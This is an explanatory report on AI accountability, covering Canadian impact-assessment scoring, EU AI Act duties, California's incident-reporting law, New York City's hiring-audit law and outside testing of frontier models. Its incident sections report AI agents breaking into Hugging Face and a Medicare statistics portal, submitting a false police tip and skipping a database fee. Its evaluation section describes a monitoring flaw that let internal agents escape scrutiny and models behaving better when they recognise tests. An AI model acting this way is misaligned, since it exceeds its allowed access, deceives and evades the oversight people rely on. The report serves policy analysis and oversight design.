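The department could also reach Level II if it knew less about the risks. Under the instructions, officials who do not know an answer must pick the lowest-scoring option. If they cannot answer risk questions that would have added six points, the raw score falls from 90 to 84, which is just under 50%. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points, but for risk questions it lowers the score of a department that has not investigated.

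The deduction can also move a system from Level IV, the highest level, to Level III if its raw score is no more than 149, or 88%, and it has enough mitigation points.

In this design's favor, the deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards early, officials must be ready to produce documents that support their answers, and publication lets outsiders challenge those answers. A department could use the arithmetic to choose its own level, though this is not evidence that any has. But a low level removes some of the outside checks that might expose a wrong answer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a tool for managing the employment insurance workload. The tool had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I, so the department did not need a peer review or a public notice. Thirty points is 18% on the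 current scale. If the department used an older version of the Secretariat's tool, which had a maximum of 126, it is 24%, close to the top of the Level I band.

### What Europe's rules require, and what they keep closed

The EU's AI Act has no scoring system. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

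- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer sends the results to a national regulator but does not have to publish the full assessment. In similar cases it can reuse the developer's assessment, which saves work but lets the developer describe the dangers of a product it is selling. Article 27 does not require deployers to involve people the system may affect, though the Act's preamble encourages it.

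The warehouse that rejected the applicant with 58 points would not have to do any of this. Hiring software counts as high-risk, but Article 27 does not cover a private employer that provides no public service. The duty would apply if a ministry owned the warehouse.

The Act also sets up an EU database in which developers must register most kinds of high-risk system before selling them. Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use and include a summary of their Article 27 assessment. But entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control omit this summary and go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. An asylum seeker therefore cannot learn from the database that a government uses AI to examine claims like theirs.

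Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, since details of a system for detecting smugglers could help them evade it. But this is a stronger reason to hide how a system works than to hide that an agency has one. Lawmakers made the exemption through the ordinary legislative process, so its usefulness to police forces does not by itself make it capture. The exemption does, however, leave the public relying on a few officials to notice if an agency misuses it.

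Article 6(3) gives developers some discretion to judge whether their own products are high-risk. A system in one of the Act's high-risk areas can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

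The developer decides whether its system qualifies. Under the text adopted in 2024, a developer that decides it does must still record its reasons and register the system, and a regulator can ask for the reasons and overrule the decision. The warehouse's software should not qualify, because scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling. But a developer might describe a similar product as sorting applications into folders, and that description would stand until a regulator examined it closely. Nobody yet knows how often that will happen, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

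### California's duty to report incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist. Singer and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law leaves these companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

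A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
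- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

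The developer first decides whether an event counts as a reportable incident. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only a yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027. The Act also protects whistleblowers and allows fines.

The definition proved too narrow within months. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

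California had considered a broader bill in 2024, which OpenAI opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says choosing the narrower one was a mistake. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Singer and colleagues also conclude that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

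### Two incidents that authorities learned of late

Two other cases from 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. In both, an agent acted on a government website and the authorities heard about it almost three months later.

| | OpenAI and Australia's Medicare | Anthropic and Philadelphia's police |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
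| Company noticed | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told the authority | 10 September | 7 or 8 October |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 or 82 days |

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. It discovered the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach, then waited another 29 days to tell Australia. The size of the review may explain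 the first delay, but not the second.

The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for about 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive. He said the company had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to, which suggests they also wanted to control when the public found out. The emails became public in November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

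In the American case, Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip about having seen someone near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. It also said it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard about the incident on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

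California's law would not have forced either company to report, because nobody died or was hurt and neither event seems to fit the other categories. If lawmakers had widened the definition but kept the 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Anthropic would have had until 13 October, so it would have met the deadline even though the police waited 81 days. The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and most of the delay in both cases came before that. A company that monitors its agents poorly would therefore have longer to report. The report would also go to an office in California, with no duty to tell Medicare or the Philadelphia police.

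Both companies eventually disclosed these incidents, and both told the authorities although the California law did not require it, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply burying bad news. But outsiders still had to rely on the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases involving federal, state and local government websites. In one, according to Bot Mutiny, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked it not to. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal. People who depend on those agencies cannot check that judgement because they do not know which agencies were involved.

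## Compulsory bias audits under New York City's hiring law

An outside audit should give an organisation less control over what others learn about it than a report it writes itself, because somebody else checks it against a stated standard. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software used in hiring and promotion. Three groups of researchers and a state auditor have since studied how well the law works.

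### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department published draft rules in September and December 2022 and final rules in April 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023).

The law applies to tools that use machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in employment decisions. The council did not define "substantially assist", so DCWP did. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool counts only if the employer:

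1. relies on the tool's output alone;
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, such as by a person.

If the warehouse that rejected the applicant with 58 points were in New York, the law would probably cover its software, because the recruiter never opens an application that scores below 70. The law would not cover the same software if the warehouse told the recruiter to read every application and give the score the same weight as work experience.

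An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool and which qualities the tool assesses. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer or the product, though the employer pays for the audit. The law does not give applicants a general right to have a person assess them instead.

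All these duties fall on the employer, although most employers rent their software from a developer. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few developers are based there. DCWP can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law leaves unclear whether violations are counted by tool, job advertisement or applicant. It also gives rejected applicants no right to sue.

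### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor then compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

**impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate**

If 200 men apply and the tool advances 60, their selection rate is 30%. If 150 women apply and the tool advances 36, theirs is 24%. The women's impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8, and the men's is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for each combination of sex and race, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

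American employers usually judge these figures by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. But an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a hiring process with a higher one may still be illegal for other reasons.

Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although the figure might help someone sue under other discrimination laws. The council expected that once results were public, applicants would avoid employers with bad ones and employers would demand fairer software.

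### Gaps that a combined figure can hide

Overall ratios can look acceptable when a smaller group is doing badly. If 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the tool advances 50 from each of the first three groups but only 32 Black women, the ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole and for Black applicants as a whole, but 0.64 for Black women. Local Law 144 would expose this gap because it requires auditors to report ratios for combinations of sex and race.

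The law is much worse at exposing a gap between employers, because DCWP's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. A large employer's data can then outweigh a small employer's in the results.

| Employer | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 (women) |
| Retail chain | 160 of 400 (40%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.89 (men) |
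| Both together | 210 of 500 (42%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 1.00 |

The warehouse could post the bottom line as its own audit, and a woman reading it would see perfect equality.

A similar problem affects tools that give scores. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If the median is 55 and the employer reads only applications that score above 70, an applicant with 58 points counts as a success in the audit although nobody reads her application. If half the men and half the women score above 55, the audit gives a ratio of 1. But if 30% of the men and 15% of the women score above 70, the women's ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.5.

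### Null compliance

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as jobseekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer whose audit can't be found may use no such tool, may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere hard to find. It may have done an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. Or it may have concluded that its tool does not "substantially assist" its decisions. The law leaves that judgment to the employer, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance"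 for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are in breach.

Employers also have good reason not to look for bias. A published audit with a low ratio could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination case can cost far more.

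The published results are therefore probably not typical. Wright and colleagues' sample contained 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, or employers with worse figures may not have published them.

### What auditors experienced

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared the law to the first pancake in the pan, which always fails but makes the later ones better.

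Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The employer hires the auditor, but the developer often holds the records, and the law does not require the developer to share them. One interviewee described having to be "kind of aggressive" with developers, and two said that confidentiality agreements had blocked access. Some employers had never recorded their applicants' race or sex. One assumed that half its applicants were women, because half of Americans are. Other interviewees said that auditors guessed people's race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid.

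The rules give auditors little guidance on which records to use. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that their own firm would never do so. This account does not show how common such cherry-picking is.

What counted as an independent auditor was also unclear. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with, and some said advisory work paid better than audits. A few early audits were done by another department of the employer, on the theory that a separate department is independent. Two interviewees pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the same client, a restriction that Local Law 144 lacks.

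Some interviewees saw benefits. One said the audits had made clients think about responsible use of AI and had given them a single document describing their system. Another said clients who were at first reluctant to share data gave full access once early results suggested a problem.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the fullest study of the results. Over 18 months they collected every published audit they could find, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because DCWP keeps no central collection. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

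At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit lists 18, and each has an independent 4% chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is about 52%. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, never by sex alone. The high share of audits with a low ratio is some evidence that the auditors were not merely telling clients what they wanted to hear, since firms doing that would not have published such figures.

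The data behind the ratios was often poor. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Neither audit could show much about how the tool treated real people.

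Pooling also occurred in practice. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools developed by HireVue that contained identical results, which probably came from the same analysis. This may have been legal, but readers could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the company named on the audit.

Missing information was an even more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, so the auditor had to leave them out of the ratios. In the earlier example, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would fall from 24% to 18% and their ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would rise above 1.4. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these extremes for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have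 been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One developer wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not seem to include the number of applicants in each group. Another audit marked every result green, for "clear", although it relied entirely on test data. This is audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to give the appearance of accountability. A company can do it without reporting a false number or breaching Local Law 144, by describing a limited calculation as a finding that its software is fair.

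### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law ineffectively from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors and where employers had posted the results. DiNapoli's office had also criticised the city's oversight of its own AI.

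Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies reviewed came from researchers' lists of companies that had already published an audit. Even a careful review of them would therefore have missed the employers most likely to be avoiding the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law, so stricter enforcement would probably bring the firm more business.

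DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and told the City Council in June 2025 that it had not received many. DiNapoli's auditors tested the system by phoning the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply, particularly since applicants often cannot know that a tool scored them.

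DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, more thorough reviews of audits and more use of the city's technology office, whose experts it had rarely consulted. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations in the state's report. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it had that power.

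Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Samuel Levine commissioner of DCWP in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early campaigns against hidden fees and subscription traps. In February, DCWP (2026) sent notices to more than 270 employment agencies as part of a campaign against those that exploit jobseekers. None of these campaigns was about bias audits. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said that enforcement of Local Law 144 would tighten if DCWP carried out the state's recommendations. Levine has since presented an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October.

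New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules. Connecticut drew on Local Law 144 for a hiring law that will take effect in October 2027, but left out compulsory audits and relies on notices to applicants and employees. Earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision.

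### Capture, poor drafting or weak administration?

The best evidence of commercial capture concerns the definition of a covered tool. A score that counts for a third of a hiring decision would "substantially assist" that decision in ordinary English, but under DCWP's rules it does so only if it outweighs every other factor. Groves and colleagues examined the 46 public comments from the last round of rulemaking, in January 2023. Developers and hiring platforms wanted a narrow law with exceptions, and one platform wanted employers to be able to use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Civil society groups asked DCWP to remove the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. DCWP kept the words, as industry had asked.

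But those words came from the council's 2021 law, so DCWP could interpret them but not repeal them. The narrow interpretation was also already in the draft rules, so the January comments on that draft may have helped it survive but could not have introduced it. The companies did not get everything they wanted. DCWP rejected internal auditors, and the law firm Proskauer noted that the final rules widened the range of statistical techniques that the law covers.

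Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees, who knew how the law had been drafted, said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. They may well be right, though auditors also stood to gain customers from a broader law. The case meets most of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The law's sponsor, Laurie Cumbo, had identified the public interest as curbing unjust hiring practices. DCWP's interpretation moved away from that interest, and companies lobbied for a narrow definition, but there is no proof that the lobbying changed the result.

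DCWP had its own reasons to prefer a narrow rule. Its then commissioner told the council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to enforce the law. Such an agency might well want to supervise fewer employers, even if no company had asked for a narrow rule. Its first-round drafts and its internal reasons for the definition would help settle whether companies influenced the rule.

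Poor drafting is enough to explain several other failures, without capture. The council set no pass mark, created no central collection of audits and put the duties on employers who often lacked the data. Weak administration best explains the misdirected calls and missed violations, which could happen without any action by a company. It explains less of what happened after December 2025. By then DCWP knew that its complaints system had failed, but it still declined to start looking for employers that had published nothing. A staff shortage could also explain that decision, but the decision lets employers decide, largely unchecked, whether the law applies to them.

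## Outside testing of the most capable models

New York's law at least obliges employers to hire an auditor, whereas frontier AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether outsiders may test their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, recommends it "where appropriate".

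The tests mostly check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. They seldom check for the kind of harm that the warehouse's applicant might suffer, so a model could pass all the usual tests and still rank women below men for a warehouse job. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the second use needs an independent check.

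### How a company arranges a test

The developer usually picks the evaluator and negotiates a private contract. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as any customer. Some companies mentioned outside tests in their reports without naming the testers.

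Evaluators have different rules about taking money from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment from companies for its independent assessments but accepts free use of their models. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses this in its reports. Evaluators who publish usually show the company a draft first so it can ask them to remove confidential details.

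A bad result does not normally stop a release, because the company, not the evaluator, decides whether to release the model. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to be able to take serious concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even very good access may achieve little if findings do not influence a company's decisions.

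Outside evaluators' access improved in 2026. In September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "embed" evaluators in the company. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access to systems, documents and colleagues that an employee doing similar work would have. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its results. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and the research organisation Transluce.

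| Evaluator and host | Period | People and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
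| Transluce at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | A team, six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that its access is "scoped", meaning limited to agreed areas. But Apollo also obtained the right to disclose those limits publicly, so outsiders can judge how much its findings are worth.

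### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator using a chat or programming interface can prove that a model is able to do something, such as write a working cyberattack, by getting the model to do it. Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder.

Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with time for 500 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it fail. After release, attackers who make 5,000 attempts between them have a 99% chance of seeing it fail. A short test may therefore find no failures simply because it was short.

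| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or programming interface | The model did something dangerous, or a safeguard failed | Whether a longer or more skilled attempt would get further |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do if someone got past its safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Internals, such as the model's weights and its activity while it works | Whether the model may be hiding an ability or deliberately doing badly | How the company uses and supervises the model |
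| Records, staff and live systems | Whether the company follows its own rules and its monitoring works | Anything the company conceals successfully |

METR had the last kind of access during its three weeks at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found a single setting that, when changed, made Anthropic's monitoring system misclassify the activity of its internal agents, giving them a much better chance of escaping scrutiny. Because of another bug, some agents started by other agents were not monitored. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and questioning a chatbot would not have revealed it.

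Access to staff is useful only if they feel free to talk. This is one reason evaluators took an interest when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute that involved contact with METR. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them, which weakens the evidence whoever runs them. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later.

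### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for outside checks on frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

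- the auditor tests the company's best-known model while a riskier one is in use internally;
- the company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the results no longer apply;
- parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out long tasks;
- the public product is secure, but thieves can reach the computers that store the model's weights.

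Auditors would examine the models and the systems built around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes safety decisions. They would check the hardware because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be training an undisclosed model. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It would leave out broader effects, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

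Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; programming interface and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
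| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company is trying to cheat, as a government might when checking a rival's compliance with a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

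The scale would be useful even if no audit reached its top level, because "independently audited" could otherwise describe anything from two weeks of questions to a year of inspections. It also shows how far current audits fall short. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for an AAL-2 audit, but the subject is much narrower than the whole company.

Audits can turn into box-ticking. If auditors work through a fixed list, a company can satisfy the list without becoming safer, and the list soon falls behind the technology. Companies can also shop for a favourable opinion. When several auditors compete for a few rich clients, one known to be strict may lose work to a more lenient rival. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

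*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that inspects the auditors, similar to the one that oversees American accounting firms. It also proposes paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, an idea with some support from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Detailed rules leave companies less room to shop for a lenient auditor but make box-ticking easier. The paper tries to balance these two dangers by standardising the process while leaving auditors free to choose their methods. Some of its authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from the proposal.

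### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 for conducting and reporting an independent evaluation. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes five requirements:

1. The evaluator gets enough access and resources, and says so publicly if it did not.
2. It discloses funding and other conflicts of interest, and no payment depends on the results.
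3. It controls the methods, the analysis and the wording of its own report.
4. It publishes enough about its methods and results for readers to interpret them.
5. It withholds dangerous or confidential details, but the developer cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator states whether any removals affect its conclusions.

The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model any question, and should ideally see the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power and time to investigate unexpected results.

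AEF-1 assesses a particular evaluation, so it reveals little about whether the evaluator will be able to do another. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators must also be able to choose what to test, continue from one model to the next, and look for serious faults without risking future access. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or access to models were at most partly independent.

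The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes beyond disclosure by asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic uses as an evaluator, may not meet this condition. It set up an evaluation practice in partnership with Anthropic, and whether it qualifies depends on what else the two companies do together.

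### The investigation at OpenAI

Outside investigators arrived on 29 July 2026, too late to prevent the harm from the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents had begun on 11 July. Testing before release would probably not have helped, because the attack came mainly from an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident.

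METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms unusually clearly. OpenAI chose the dates investigators could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the review. It did not pay METR but provided about $400,000 worth of free model use. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

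OpenAI was also cooperative. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied more data after they complained of gaps. The published findings were embarrassing because they showed that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. This is rare direct evidence that dependence on access can influence what an evaluator writes. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires deliberate and effective action by the company. METR could worry about its next invitation without any threat from OpenAI, so a test limited to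 pressure would miss this kind of influence.

### The British and American government testers

Governments can also test models, and their testers do not depend on companies for money. The two best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were called "AI Safety Institutes" until 2025.

The British and American AI institutes and the international network to which both belong have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 and directed it towards security risks and crime, saying it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute CAISI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems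 and to help industry write voluntary standards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, according to DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry.

Neither body began with legal power to demand a model or block its release. Both have relied on agreements with developers, although the United States now has a separate framework for reviewing models before release. A company that dislikes a government tester's findings can therefore offer less access next time, much as it could with METR.

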